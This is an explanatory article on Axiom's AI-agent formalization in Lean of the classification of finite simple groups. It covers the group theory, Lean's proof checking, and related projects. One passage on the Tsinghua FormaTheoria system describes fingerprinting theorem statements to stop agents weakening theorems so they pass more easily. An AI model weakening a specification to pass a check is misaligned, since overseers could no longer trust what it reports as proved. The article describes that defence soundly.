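# Axiom's Lean formalization of the classification of finite simple groups

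## What the theorem says and what Axiom released

On 26 October 2026 the startup Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the major theorems of twentieth-century mathematics. Groups describe symmetry. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, which do not break down further. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's announcement post, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The company calls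 the result the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification.

Axiom, a young company, raised $200 million in March 2026 in a round led by Menlo Ventures that valued it at $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Its main product, AxiomProver, translates mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean and develops proofs there. By May, five journals had accepted human-written papers that rest on AxiomProver's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

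The October release consists of the Lean code, the blog post, an interactive map of the proof and a research paper. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 2.05 million declarations (named definitions and theorems), 100 milestones (the major intermediate theorems) and 715 papers and books, and credits 31 people. The 35-page paper covers one ingredient of the proof, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, because the agents found an error in a published argument for it from 1986. This was the most serious of 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve, but it did not invalidate the theorem or the classification.

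### Groups and their simple factors

A cube has 24 rotations that leave its appearance unchanged, because any of its six faces can go on top and the cube can then be turned to any of four positions. One rotation followed by another gives a rotation from the same 24, and each has an inverse that undoes it. These rotations form a group. *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Testa, 2026) defines a group for students as a set with an associative way of combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The *order* of a finite group is the number of its elements.

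Two groups are *isomorphic* if they differ only in the labels on their elements. Every rotation of the cube rearranges its four long diagonals, and each of the 24 possible rearrangements comes from exactly one rotation. The cube's rotations are therefore isomorphic to the shuffles of four cards. Group theorists normally count isomorphic groups as one.

A subgroup is a group inside a larger one. The identity and the half-turn about the cube's vertical axis form a subgroup of order 2. Tipping the cube onto its side changes this subgroup, because the vertical half-turn becomes a horizontal one. A *normal* subgroup is one that no such change of viewpoint alters: $N$ is normal in $G$ if $gng^{-1}$ lies in $N$ for every $n$ in $N$ and every $g$ in $G$. The identity and the half-turns about all three axes through opposite faces form a normal subgroup of order 4, since tipping the cube only swaps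 these half-turns among themselves.

Normal subgroups matter because a group can be divided by them. If we treat two rotations of the cube as the same whenever they differ by one of those four elements, then a rotation is determined only by how it rearranges the three axes. The 6 possible rearrangements form a group, the quotient $G/N$. The group of order 24 thus breaks down into one of order 4 and one of order 6. The group of order 4 breaks down into two of order 2, and the group of order 6 into one of order 3 and one of order 2. The process stops there because the order of a subgroup always divides the order of the group, and 2 and 3 are prime.

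A *simple group* is a nontrivial group whose only normal subgroups are itself and the trivial group, which contains just the identity. Breaking up a finite group $G$ completely means finding a chain

$$\{1\} = G_0 \subset G_1 \subset \cdots \subset G_n = G$$

in which each $G_i$ is normal in $G_{i+1}$ and each quotient $G_{i+1}/G_i$ is simple. These quotients are the *composition factors* of $G$. A group may have many such chains, but by the Jordan–Hölder theorem they all yield the same factors, each the same number of times, though possibly in a different order.

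Decomposing a finite group into simple groups is usually compared to factoring a whole number into primes. Unlike a number's prime factors, though, a group's composition factors don't determine it. For example, there are fifteen different groups of order 24, and all of them have composition factors of orders 2, 2, 2 and 3. A complete list of the finite simple groups therefore leaves open how many ways there are to put them together.

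All the factors so far have had prime order. The smallest simple group of any other kind has order 60, and it too can be described geometrically, as the group of rotations of a regular icosahedron. It consists of the identity, 15 half-turns, 20 turns through a third of a circle, 12 through a fifth and 12 through two fifths. A normal subgroup contains either all the rotations of one of these kinds or none, because a change of viewpoint can carry any rotation to any other of its kind. The order of a normal subgroup must therefore be 1 plus the sum of some, all or none of the numbers 15, 20, 12 and 12, and it must also divide 60. Adding one, two or three of those numbers to 1 never gives a divisor of 60, so the only normal subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, which means the group is simple.

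### The list of finite simple groups

The *cyclic groups of prime order* are the most basic entries. For a prime $p$, the group consists of the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ under addition that wraps around to 0 after $p-1$. These are the only simple groups that are abelian, meaning that the order of combining two elements never matters.

The next family is the *alternating groups*. A shuffle of $n$ cards is even if an even number of swaps can produce it, and the even shuffles form the group $A_n$, of order $n!/2$. $A_n$ is simple when $n$ is at least 5. $A_5$, with 60 elements, is isomorphic to the icosahedral group just described. $A_6$ has order 360 and $A_7$ has order 2,520.

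Sixteen further families make up the *groups of Lie type*, which are built from matrices over finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. One with $q$ elements exists exactly when $q$ is a power of a prime. The simplest family comes from the two-by-two matrices of determinant 1 over such a field, with each matrix and its negative treated as the same. This gives the group $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$, which for odd $q$ has order $q(q^2-1)/2$. For $q=7$ the order is 168, that of the second smallest nonabelian simple group. The rest of the six "classical" families come from larger matrices and from matrices that preserve extra geometric structure. The ten "exceptional" families need more elaborate constructions. The Suzuki groups are one of these families, and the smallest simple group among them has order 29,120.

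The 26 *sporadic groups* fit into none of this. Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups*, an entry in an online reference work on group theory, gives the order of every one. Most of their names record the mathematicians who found or predicted them:

| Sporadic groups | Number | Smallest, with order | Largest, with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu | 5 | $M_{11}$: 7,920 | $M_{24}$: 244,823,040 |
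| Janko | 4 | $J_1$: 175,560 | $J_4$: about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Conway | 3 | $\mathrm{Co}_3$: 495,766,656,000 | $\mathrm{Co}_1$: about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fischer | 3 | $\mathrm{Fi}_{22}$: about 6.5 × 10¹³ | $\mathrm{Fi}_{24}'$: about 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Held, Higman–Sims, Harada–Norton, Lyons, McLaughlin, O'Nan, Rudvalis, Suzuki, Thompson, Baby Monster, Monster | 11 | Higman–Sims: 44,352,000 | Monster: about 8 × 10⁵³ |

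The Monster is the largest sporadic simple group, though Axiom at one point calls it the largest finite simple group in its announcement. The infinite families have no largest member, and even the smallest group in the exceptional family $E_8$, of order about 3 × 10⁷⁴, is larger than the Monster.

A few small members of the families on the list are not simple, including $\mathrm{PSL}(2,2)$ and $\mathrm{PSL}(2,3)$. Some groups also appear more than once. For example, $A_5$ is isomorphic to both $\mathrm{PSL}(2,4)$ and $\mathrm{PSL}(2,5)$, and $A_8$ is isomorphic to $\mathrm{PSL}(4,2)$. The theorem allows repetitions because it requires only that each simple group appear somewhere on the list. The Tits group, of order 17,971,200, is an index-2 subgroup of a group of Lie type that is not itself simple. Most authors include the Tits group in that group's family, while others count it as a 27th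 sporadic group.

### Finding groups and proving the list complete

Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s. Zvonimir Janko found the next one in 1965, and more followed quickly. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted the Monster in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980 as a group of symmetries of a 196,884-dimensional algebra.

A mathematician can describe a group, compute its order and prove that it is simple without knowing what other simple groups exist. Höhn (2026) did this by computer in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, a month before Axiom's announcement. His atlas contains eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, with checked proofs of their orders and simplicity. He states that it does not include the proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete.

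No number of examples could provide that proof. Between Mathieu's discoveries and Janko's, a mathematician might reasonably have believed that there were five sporadic groups. Searching all groups up to some fixed order could not have confirmed this, because a sixth might be larger. The proof has to start from a group $G$ known only to be finite and simple, and identify it with an entry on the list. Most of the difficulty of the classification lies in this argument.

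The proof studies the unknown group $G$ through its *involutions*, the non-identity elements that give the identity when applied twice, such as a half-turn of the cube. Walter Feit and John Thompson showed in 1963 that a finite simple group of odd order must be abelian, and an older theorem of Cauchy shows that every group of even order contains an involution. So unless $G$ is cyclic of prime order, it has at least one involution $t$. In 1954, Richard Brauer had urged mathematicians to identify simple groups by studying the *centralizer* of an involution, written $C_G(t)$, which is the subgroup of all elements that commute with $t$. In the cube group, the centralizer of the vertical half-turn consists of the 8 rotations that keep the vertical axis in place or turn it upside down. A centralizer is usually much smaller than the whole group, and so easier to study.

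The Unbalanced Group Theorem also uses the notation $O(G)$ for the largest normal subgroup of odd order in $G$. In the cube group, $O(G)$ is trivial because the normal subgroups have orders 1, 4, 12 and 24. In the group of all 6 rearrangements of three objects, it has order 3 and consists of the identity and the two cyclic shifts. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), a short blog post about Axiom's paper of the same title, defines $G$ as unbalanced if, for some involution $t$, the subgroup $O(C_G(t))$ does not lie inside $O(G)$.

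The alternating group $A_7$ is an example of an unbalanced group. Let $t$ be the shuffle of seven cards that swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Any shuffle that commutes with $t$ must keep the last three cards among themselves, so the cyclic shifts of those three cards form a normal subgroup of order 3 in the centralizer. The centralizer has order 24, whose largest odd divisor is 3, so $O(C_G(t))$ has order 3. But $O(A_7)$ is trivial because $A_7$ is simple and of even order, so it cannot contain $O(C_G(t))$. The group $A_5$ is balanced because every involution in it has a centralizer of order 4, which has no nontrivial subgroup of odd order. The Unbalanced Group Theorem identifies the groups that, like $A_7$, are unbalanced.

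### How Lean checks a proof

Papers in group theory leave out steps that a specialist is expected to fill in. *Formalization* means rewriting a proof with every step included, each so basic that a computer can check it mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains in its report on recent projects of this kind. A human proof can also rely on centuries of published work, while a formalization can start only from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes this difficulty in its account of a similar project. For Lean users, the main source of formalized mathematics is Mathlib, a community library in which people review each other's contributions before adding them. It has definitions of groups, normal subgroups and simple groups, and thousands of theorems that a new proof can cite.

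Here is a complete Lean theorem about groups.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem involution_inv {G : Type*} [Group G] (t : G)
    (h : t * t = 1) : t⁻¹ = t :=
  inv_eq_of_mul_eq_one_right h
```

Everything from the name up to `:=` is the statement. If $t$ is an element of any group $G$, and $t$ combined with itself gives the identity (the assumption `h`), then $t$ is its own inverse. The last line is the proof. It applies a Mathlib theorem, that if $ab = 1$ then $a^{-1} = b$, to `h`, with $t$ as both $a$ and $b$.

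To check the proof, Lean first expands the last line into a full proof term, a formal expression with every detail filled in. Then the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs, computes which statement that term proves. The kernel accepts the proof if this agrees with the statement in the theorem and rejects it otherwise. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the check resembles an ordinary programming language's check that a function meant to return a whole number does return one. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an AI agent wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it. That is why 43.1 million lines of machine-written code can count as evidence for the theorem before anyone has read them.

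The kernel also does not check whether a theorem's name fits its statement. The theorem above is called `involution_inv`, but its assumption also holds when $t$ is the identity, which is not an involution. This mismatch is harmless because the statement is only slightly more general than the name suggests. But the kernel would accept the same short file if the theorem were named `classification_of_finite_simple_groups`. To know what has been proved, someone has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

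Acceptance depends on axioms as well, the assumptions that Lean takes on without proof. Three are standard:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from any collection known to be nonempty, one may take an element.
- `Quot.sound`: when one divides a collection by a relation, related elements become equal.

Anyone can add other axioms, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* has an example in which the user declares a contradiction as an axiom and then proves in one line that 2 equals 5. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the conclusion follows from that axiom. The command `#print axioms` is the safeguard. It lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. The list also shows when a proof relies on a long calculation run in compiled code for speed, which makes its correctness depend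 on Lean's compiler as well as on the kernel.

The same command also detects missing proofs. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof that hasn't been written. Large projects would be hard to manage without it, since it lets one person build on a lemma that another has yet to prove. The placeholder uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, which the command lists for every theorem that depends on the missing proof, even indirectly. A project with no `sorry` can still be incomplete, however. According to the notes to a Lean formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a result that nobody has stated produces no `sorry`. The check therefore has to start from the project's main theorem.

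Axiom's main theorem states that every finite simple group is isomorphic to one of the groups on a list that the code constructs. Axiom states in its repository that the proof contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account of the project by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

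## Choosing which written proof to follow

A formalizer needs a written proof to translate, and the classification has two. The first-generation proof is the original one, spread over articles and books that mostly appeared between 1955 and 1983. The second-generation proof is a rewriting of it in a series of volumes. Daniel Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began this project in 1981, and Ronald Solomon joined them later. Both proofs are based on the strategy Brauer proposed in 1954.

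### From a centralizer to the whole group

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some finite simple groups are missing from the list, and let $G$ be a smallest one. Every simple group smaller than $G$ is then on the list, so, as Testa explains, every proper subgroup of $G$ has only known composition factors. This includes the centralizer $C_G(t)$ of an involution $t$, which cannot be all of $G$ because then $t$ and the identity would form a normal subgroup. The task is then to determine $G$ from what is known about $C_G(t)$.

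The centralizer is usually a tiny part of the group, but Brauer and Kenneth Fowler showed in 1955 that only finitely many finite simple groups can contain an involution with a given centralizer. Often there are just one or two. For example, the invertible two-by-two matrices over the field with three elements form a group of order 48. That group is the centralizer of an involution in $\mathrm{PSL}(3,3)$, of order 5,616, and in the Mathieu group $M_{11}$, of order 7,920, but in no other simple group. Asking which simple groups have a given centralizer can also reveal new groups. Janko found his first sporadic group in 1965 while studying simple groups with an involution centralizer built from a group of order 2 and a copy of $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$. He could not rule out the case $q=5$, which turned out to occur in a new group.

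The strategy needs an involution to start from, which the Feit–Thompson theorem of 1963 guarantees. The 255-page proof shows that every finite group of odd order is *solvable*, meaning that all its composition factors have prime order, so a nonabelian finite simple group must have even order. Feit and Thompson also began with a smallest counterexample, but they had no involutions to use. They determined its maximal subgroups and how these overlap, ruled out most of the possible configurations with character theory (the study of a group through traces of matrices), and eliminated the last one by a long calculation with generators and relations. Their proof was also the only long part of the classification that people had formalized before AI agents took up the rest.

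### A worked example

The smallest nonabelian simple group, $A_5$, shows how a centralizer can determine a group. Every involution in $A_5$ has a centralizer of order 4. A short argument using a few standard theorems proves that any nonabelian finite simple group with this property is isomorphic to $A_5$.

Let $V$ be a *Sylow 2-subgroup* of $G$, a subgroup whose order is the largest power of 2 that divides $g$. Every finite group has one, and any two are conjugate. Some involution in $V$ commutes with all of $V$, so $V$ lies in a centralizer of order 4. Since 4 is a power of 2, $V$ is that whole centralizer. $V$ is not cyclic, because no nonabelian simple group has a cyclic Sylow 2-subgroup. It therefore consists of the identity and three involutions that commute with one another, and the centralizer of each involution is $V$. So two different Sylow 2-subgroups have only the identity in common.

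Let $N$ be the *normalizer* of $V$, the subgroup of all $x$ with $xVx^{-1}=V$. Its elements permute the three involutions in $V$, and only the elements of $V$ fix all three. The order of $N$ is therefore 4 times a divisor of 6, and the divisor must be odd, so it is 1 or 3. A theorem of William Burnside rules out 1 for a simple group. So $N$ has order 12 and is a copy of $A_4$, with three involutions and four subgroups of order 3.

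There are $g/12$ Sylow 2-subgroups, and each has three involutions that lie in no other, so $G$ has $g/4$ involutions. The cosets $Nx$ divide $G$ into $g/12$ blocks of 12 elements each. The block $N$ contains three involutions, and the other $g/12-1$ blocks contain the remaining $g/4-3$, an average of exactly three per block.

No block has more than three involutions. If $s$ and $s'$ are involutions in the same block outside $N$, then $h=ss'$ lies in $N$, and $shs=h^{-1}$, so $h$ also lies in $sNs$. The intersection of $N$ and $sNs$ contains no involution, since such an involution would lie in both $V$ and $sVs$, which would make them equal and put $s$ in $N$. The intersection therefore has odd order dividing 12, which is 1 or 3, so there are at most three choices for $h$. Since the average is also three, every block has exactly three involutions. So each involution outside $N$ inverts exactly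 one of the four subgroups of order 3 in $N$, meaning that it conjugates each element of that subgroup to its inverse.

Let $D$ be one of these four subgroups, and let $C$ be its centralizer, of order $c$. No involution lies in $C$, because an involution's centralizer has order 4 and has no room for $D$. So $c$ is odd. If an involution $s$ inverts $D$, then $s$ maps $C$ to itself and commutes with nothing in $C$ except the identity. On a group of odd order, this forces $s$ to invert every element. Each of the $c$ products $sx$, with $x$ in $C$, is then an involution that inverts $D$, and there are no others. The four subgroups are conjugate, so each accounts for the same number of involutions:

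$$\frac{g}{4}-3=4c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g=16c+12.$$

Since $c$ is the order of a subgroup, it divides $g$ and therefore divides 12. It is an odd multiple of 3, so $c=3$ and $g=60$. The group $G$ permutes the five cosets of $N$, and because $G$ is simple, different elements of $G$ permute them differently. So $G$ is isomorphic to a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and the only such group is $A_5$.

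The argument takes a page because the centralizer has only four elements. The Monster has two kinds of involution centralizer, and the smaller has order about 1.4 × 10²⁶.

### Three branches of the proof

The full proof splits into branches according to what the centralizers look like. Three neighbouring alternating groups fall into three different branches. In each group, let $t$ swap the first card with the second and the third with the fourth.

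In $A_9$, five cards remain, and their even shuffles form a copy of $A_5$ that is normal in the centralizer of $t$. A nonabelian simple normal subgroup like this is called a *component*. The full definition also allows groups that become simple only after division by their centre, and subgroups that are normal in a normal subgroup, and so on down a chain. In $A_8$, only four cards remain, and their even shuffles form a group of order 12, which has no component. $A_8$ is of *characteristic 2 type*, which means that the normalizer of any nontrivial subgroup of 2-power order has a normal subgroup of 2-power order containing every element of the normalizer that commutes with all of that normal subgroup. $A_7$ is one of the small cases.

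Testa explains where the division comes from by comparing involutions in $\mathrm{SL}(3,q)$, the group of three-by-three matrices of determinant 1 over the field with $q$ elements. If $q$ is odd, the diagonal matrix with entries $-1,-1,1$ is an involution. The matrices that commute with it consist of a two-by-two block and a single entry, so its centralizer contains $\mathrm{SL}(2,q)$, a smaller group of Lie type. If $q$ is a power of 2, then $-1=1$ and that matrix is the identity. The involutions are instead matrices such as the identity with one extra 1 off the diagonal, and their centralizers are solvable. Likewise, most groups of Lie type over fields of odd order have components in their involution centralizers, and groups of Lie type over fields of even order are of characteristic 2 type.

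**The small cases** come first because the general methods compare the centralizers of several commuting involutions, and a small group may not have enough of them. A group counts as small here if it has no subgroup of order 8 in which every element except the identity is an involution. Mathematicians studied these groups by working from the possible structures of the Sylow 2-subgroup. Gorenstein and John Walter showed that a simple group whose Sylow 2-subgroup is dihedral, like the symmetry group of a regular polygon, is $A_7$ or $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$ for odd $q$ above 3. Jonathan Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein handled two further structures, quasi-dihedral and wreathed, in another long paper.

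Another special case, which can overlap with these, is a group with a *strongly embedded* subgroup, such as $N$ in the worked example. This means that $N$ has even order, but its intersection with any other conjugate of itself has odd order. The general methods can fail for such a group even when it is large. The Bender–Suzuki theorem shows that the simple groups with a strongly embedded subgroup are three families of Lie type over fields of even order. The counting argument above is a small-scale version of part of Helmut Bender's proof.

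**In the component branch**, a centralizer in an unknown group could have a normal subgroup of odd order large enough to obscure the rest of its structure. The centralizer of $t$ in $A_7$ has one of order 3. The usual remedy is to show that the odd-order parts of different centralizers fit together into one odd-order subgroup of $G$, which must then be trivial because $G$ is simple. The Unbalanced Group Theorem handles the groups where this fails. With the odd-order subgroups dealt with, a 1975 theorem of Michael Aschbacher's provides, with some exceptions, a component $K$ in a *standard* position, so that little else in $G$ commutes with it. For each known possibility for $K$, the proof then determines which simple groups contain it as a standard component. If $K$ is $A_5$, these include $A_9$ and the sporadic groups $J_1$, $J_2$ and $M_{12}$.

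**In the characteristic 2 branch**, involution centralizers give much less information, so the proof uses elements of odd prime order instead. In a group of Lie type over a field of even order, the centralizers of these elements tend to have components. The method again needs enough commuting elements, this time of some odd prime order. Let $e(G)$ be the largest $k$ for which some normalizer of a nontrivial 2-subgroup contains $k$ independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order. When $e(G)$ is at least 3, versions of the earlier methods work. When it is 1 or 2, the group is *quasithin*, and neither involutions nor elements of odd order give enough information. $A_8$ is quasithin, and so is the far larger sporadic group $J_4$. For these groups, the proof works out how two large subgroups that share a Sylow 2-subgroup can generate a simple group. The quasithin case is the longest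 single case of the classification.

Each branch ends with a group $G$ that has the same local structure as some group on the list, and one must still prove that the two are isomorphic. In the worked example, five cosets were enough. For a group of Lie type, one usually finds small subgroups that generate $G$ and checks the relations between them, because those relations determine the whole group. Testa notes that each sporadic group needs its own treatment. Griess constructed the Monster in 1980, and in 1989 he and two colleagues published a proof that only one group fits its local description.

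### How complete the proof was

For most of this history, nobody could have written down the theorem in full. Mathematicians found 21 new sporadic groups between 1965 and 1974 (Solomon, 1995, *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*), so the list of groups kept growing while they were proving parts of the theorem. There was no overall plan until 1972, when Gorenstein set out a programme of 16 steps. These ran from groups with few commuting involutions to the general characteristic 2 case, with a separate step for the quasithin groups. Few colleagues thought he would see it finished. Seven years later, Aschbacher wrote in *An Introduction to the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (1979) that the classification "now seems close at hand".

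Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the case of the quasithin groups was unfinished. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on it, which he never finished or published, and other authors had relied on the result. The gap was serious because the quasithin groups include several sporadic groups, and without a proof nobody could rule out another, undiscovered one. Aschbacher wrote in a 2004 article, extracted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that the proof was somewhat controversial even in the 1980s because of its length and complexity.

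Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof that fills two volumes and 1,221 pages. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, treats this work as the end of the first-generation proof. One more repair followed in 2008, and neither repair added a group to the list. In the component branch, $K$ may be a known simple group enlarged by a centre. An old mistake about how large that centre can be for the Mathieu group $M_{22}$ had led people to leave out a case, which Koichiro Harada and Solomon supplied.

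Specialists knew about the first of these gaps for years and only needed someone to do the work of filling it. The second was an omission from a list of cases, and nobody noticed it for more than two decades, while mathematicians routinely used the theorem. A formal proof rules out this kind of omission because Lean does not accept a proof by cases until every case is proved.

Both repairs came from people who had worked on the original proof, and there was concern that such people were becoming scarce. Few students entered the field after 1983 because its main problem seemed solved. Gorenstein died in 1992, and his collaborators grew old. Mathematicians had written the original papers for a few dozen colleagues who knew the techniques from seminars and preprints. Without those colleagues, a later reader might be unable to tell whether a doubtful step was a gap or an argument that specialists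 had once found obvious. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published a 350-page overview of the proof, partly to guide later readers. Axiom still turned to Lyons and Solomon when its agents got stuck on the Unbalanced Group Theorem in October 2026, and the way forward started from a theory that Solomon had published in 1976.

### The second-generation proof

The more ambitious way to preserve the proof was to rewrite it. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, called the job, then partly done, Herculean. The original proof had grown without a plan, with duplicated work and false starts. The rewriters had the benefit of hindsight and knew the complete list of groups from the beginning. They aim to produce a detailed proof that rests on a small, explicit set of established background results, according to the abstract of Solomon's talk *Highlights from the Classification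 of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023).

The second-generation volumes shorten the proof in large part by working throughout inside a smallest counterexample to the whole classification, so that every smaller simple group is already known. Many first-generation theorems instead apply to every finite group of some kind. Gorenstein and Walter's result, for instance, covers all finite groups with dihedral Sylow 2-subgroups, whether or not they are simple, and its proof could not assume anything about the simple groups inside them. Working inside a smallest counterexample also keeps the definitions the same from one volume to the next, but the intermediate theorems hold only under that assumption, and some are of little use until the last volume is finished.

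The last volume of the second-generation proof was still unfinished in 2026. Solomon's abstract gives a planned total of 12 volumes, and the series has reached the tenth. That volume, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*, by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, has 570 pages and covers only the first case of one of its two main theorems. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on an earlier attempt to formalize parts of the classification, still described the second-generation programme as continuing.

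The second-generation proof still uses the odd order theorem as a background result and relies on Aschbacher and Smith for the quasithin groups. Formalizing either the first- or the second-generation proof would therefore require translating the same 1,221 pages on the quasithin case.

### What Axiom chose and what it cost

Axiom followed the first-generation proof, as Cureton and colleagues state on the project's website. The second-generation proof had not been fully published, which is by itself a strong argument for this choice. Anyone formalizing it would have had to write the missing volumes or join the two proofs. Joining them is awkward because they divide the groups differently. The second generation replaces characteristic 2 type with a broader condition, so a theorem from one proof often covers slightly more or slightly less than the other needs.

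Axiom's agents were following a 1986 paper by Walter when they found that one of its steps was false. The second-generation volumes were an obvious place to look for a substitute, but taking the argument from there would have added many new dependencies, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom stayed within the older literature and proved a new theorem to get around the false step. Avoiding new dependencies is a weaker reason for the original choice of proof, since a project that had begun with the second generation would already have had them.

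The older proof has another advantage when dozens of agents work at once. A theorem about all finite groups with a certain property can be stated on its own, so one agent can prove it without knowing how the rest of the classification goes, while other agents use the statement. Seven months before Axiom's release, Testa suggested that the proof's mixture of broad principles and separate case arguments might help to parallelize an automated formalization, though he also called the project daunting.

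The main difficulty was the state of the sources. Nie and colleagues describe the problems that formalizers meet in this literature. Authors leave dependencies unstated. Two papers may define the same object differently or use one name for different objects, and a third may switch between the versions without comment. For example, unitary groups are defined over a field with $q^2$ elements, and some authors label the group by $q$ while others label it by $q^2$, so the same symbol can stand for two groups of very different size. A specialist sees at once which is meant. In Lean, even if two theorems are each faithful to their source, someone may have to prove that their definitions agree before one can be applied in the proof of the other.

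The plan that Axiom gave its agents at the start drew on 139 papers and books, and the finished project lists 715, according to Cureton and colleagues. The two figures may not count quite the same things, but a fivefold increase is unsurprising in a literature where each paper relies on others that it cites only in passing. Following a series that lists its background results in advance would probably have led to fewer unexpected sources.

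Older papers also contain mistakes. 虎嗅网 quotes Aschbacher's view that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without errors, and the 34 noteworthy departures from the published record support this. It is unclear how many of these Axiom would have avoided with the newer text. At least one, a false equation in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, is in a part that both proofs share. Some of the computer calculations behind the classification have never been thoroughly checked, as Testa points out, and they would need to be checked with either proof.

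Axiom encountered the mistake that took the most effort to fix, the one in Walter's paper, because of which first-generation proof it followed. The first-generation literature often contains more than one proof of the same result, because several people were working on the same problems at the same time. After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter first-generation argument that reaches the required conclusion without the new theorem, 机器之心 reports. Axiom could have avoided the detour only by already knowing which of the competing papers to trust.

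## Reusing earlier formal proofs

The classification rests on the Feit–Thompson theorem, which had been formally proved fourteen years before Axiom began. According to Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research Cambridge and his colleagues finished the formal proof on 20 September 2012, after more than six years of work. They wrote it in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, describes the proof as constructive, meaning it never infers that something exists merely because its absence would be contradictory.

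Nie and colleagues put the Rocq code at about 150,000 lines, of which about 40,000 are specific to the theorem. The rest is a library of algebra and finite group theory. Gonthier's team mainly followed two later books, one by Bender and George Glauberman on the maximal subgroups and one by Thomas Peterfalvi on the character theory, rather than the original paper.

A Lean project cannot simply import this work, because Lean's kernel does not read Rocq proofs. The libraries also represent groups differently. In the Rocq library a finite group is usually a subset of some larger finite group, while in Mathlib it is a type with its own multiplication. Moving the proof to Lean therefore means restating the definitions and rebuilding the arguments on top of them. Morrison, in *Feit–Thompson odd-order theorem*, posed this as a challenge for lean-eval, a benchmark run by the Lean community, and noted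 that no Lean port existed. The theorem to be proved is short:

```lean
theorem odd_order {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G]
    (h : Odd (Nat.card G)) : IsSolvable G
```

Here `Nat.card G` is the order of $G$. Every term comes from Mathlib, so a reader can check the statement without learning any new definitions. By August 2026 two separate projects had proved the theorem in Lean with AI agents, and one of them had gone well beyond it.

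### From the literature to Lean at Tsinghua

That project is FormaTheoria, by a team at Tsinghua University and Damiano Testa of the University of Warwick. The team made its first commit to the project's repository, Qiuzhen-CFSG, on 22 January 2026 and had completed its fourth major theorem by 2 August, according to 科学网's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026). By then the repository held more than 994,000 lines of Lean.

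Work on a theorem starts from a pointer to a numbered result in a book or paper. A search agent finds the pages and another agent converts them to text, keeping the page images in case the text is unclear. A translator agent then writes the statement in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof. If the statement needs a definition that the library lacks, the system first formalizes that definition by the same procedure, then restarts the translation.

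A separate agent compares each translated statement with the source. It starts fresh each time and does not see the translator's reasoning. It has a checklist of common mistakes, such as moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions, or using a Mathlib definition that differs subtly from the one in the book.

Once a statement passes review, another agent tries to prove it. If the proof is too hard, a further agent proposes simpler lemmas and adds them to a graph of the proof. The graph also records lemmas found to be false or unworkable, so that later attempts do not repeat them. To stop agents from weakening a theorem to make it easier to prove, the system computes a digital fingerprint of every existing statement before an agent starts and rejects the work if any fingerprint has changed. It also rejects proofs that use extra axioms.

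Some bad translations are discovered only when another proof needs the theorem. The first Lean version of Peterfalvi's result 12.6, for example, had its own conclusions among its assumptions, so the agents proved it trivially. While working on result 12.16, they found that they could not use it, because they would first have had to prove those conclusions. A reconciling agent handles such conflicts by comparing the two passages and repairing the Lean code. Since a repair can change statements that other agents rely on, only one reconciling agent runs at a time, and everything else pauses until it finishes.

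Many conflicts come from the books themselves. In one definition, Bender and Glauberman require a property of every complement to a certain subgroup $H$ of a group $M$, while Peterfalvi requires it of just one. A complement to $H$ is a subgroup that meets $H$ only in the identity and whose product with $H$ is $M$. The two definitions are equivalent because all the complements are conjugate, but Lean requires a proof of this, which the agents supplied.

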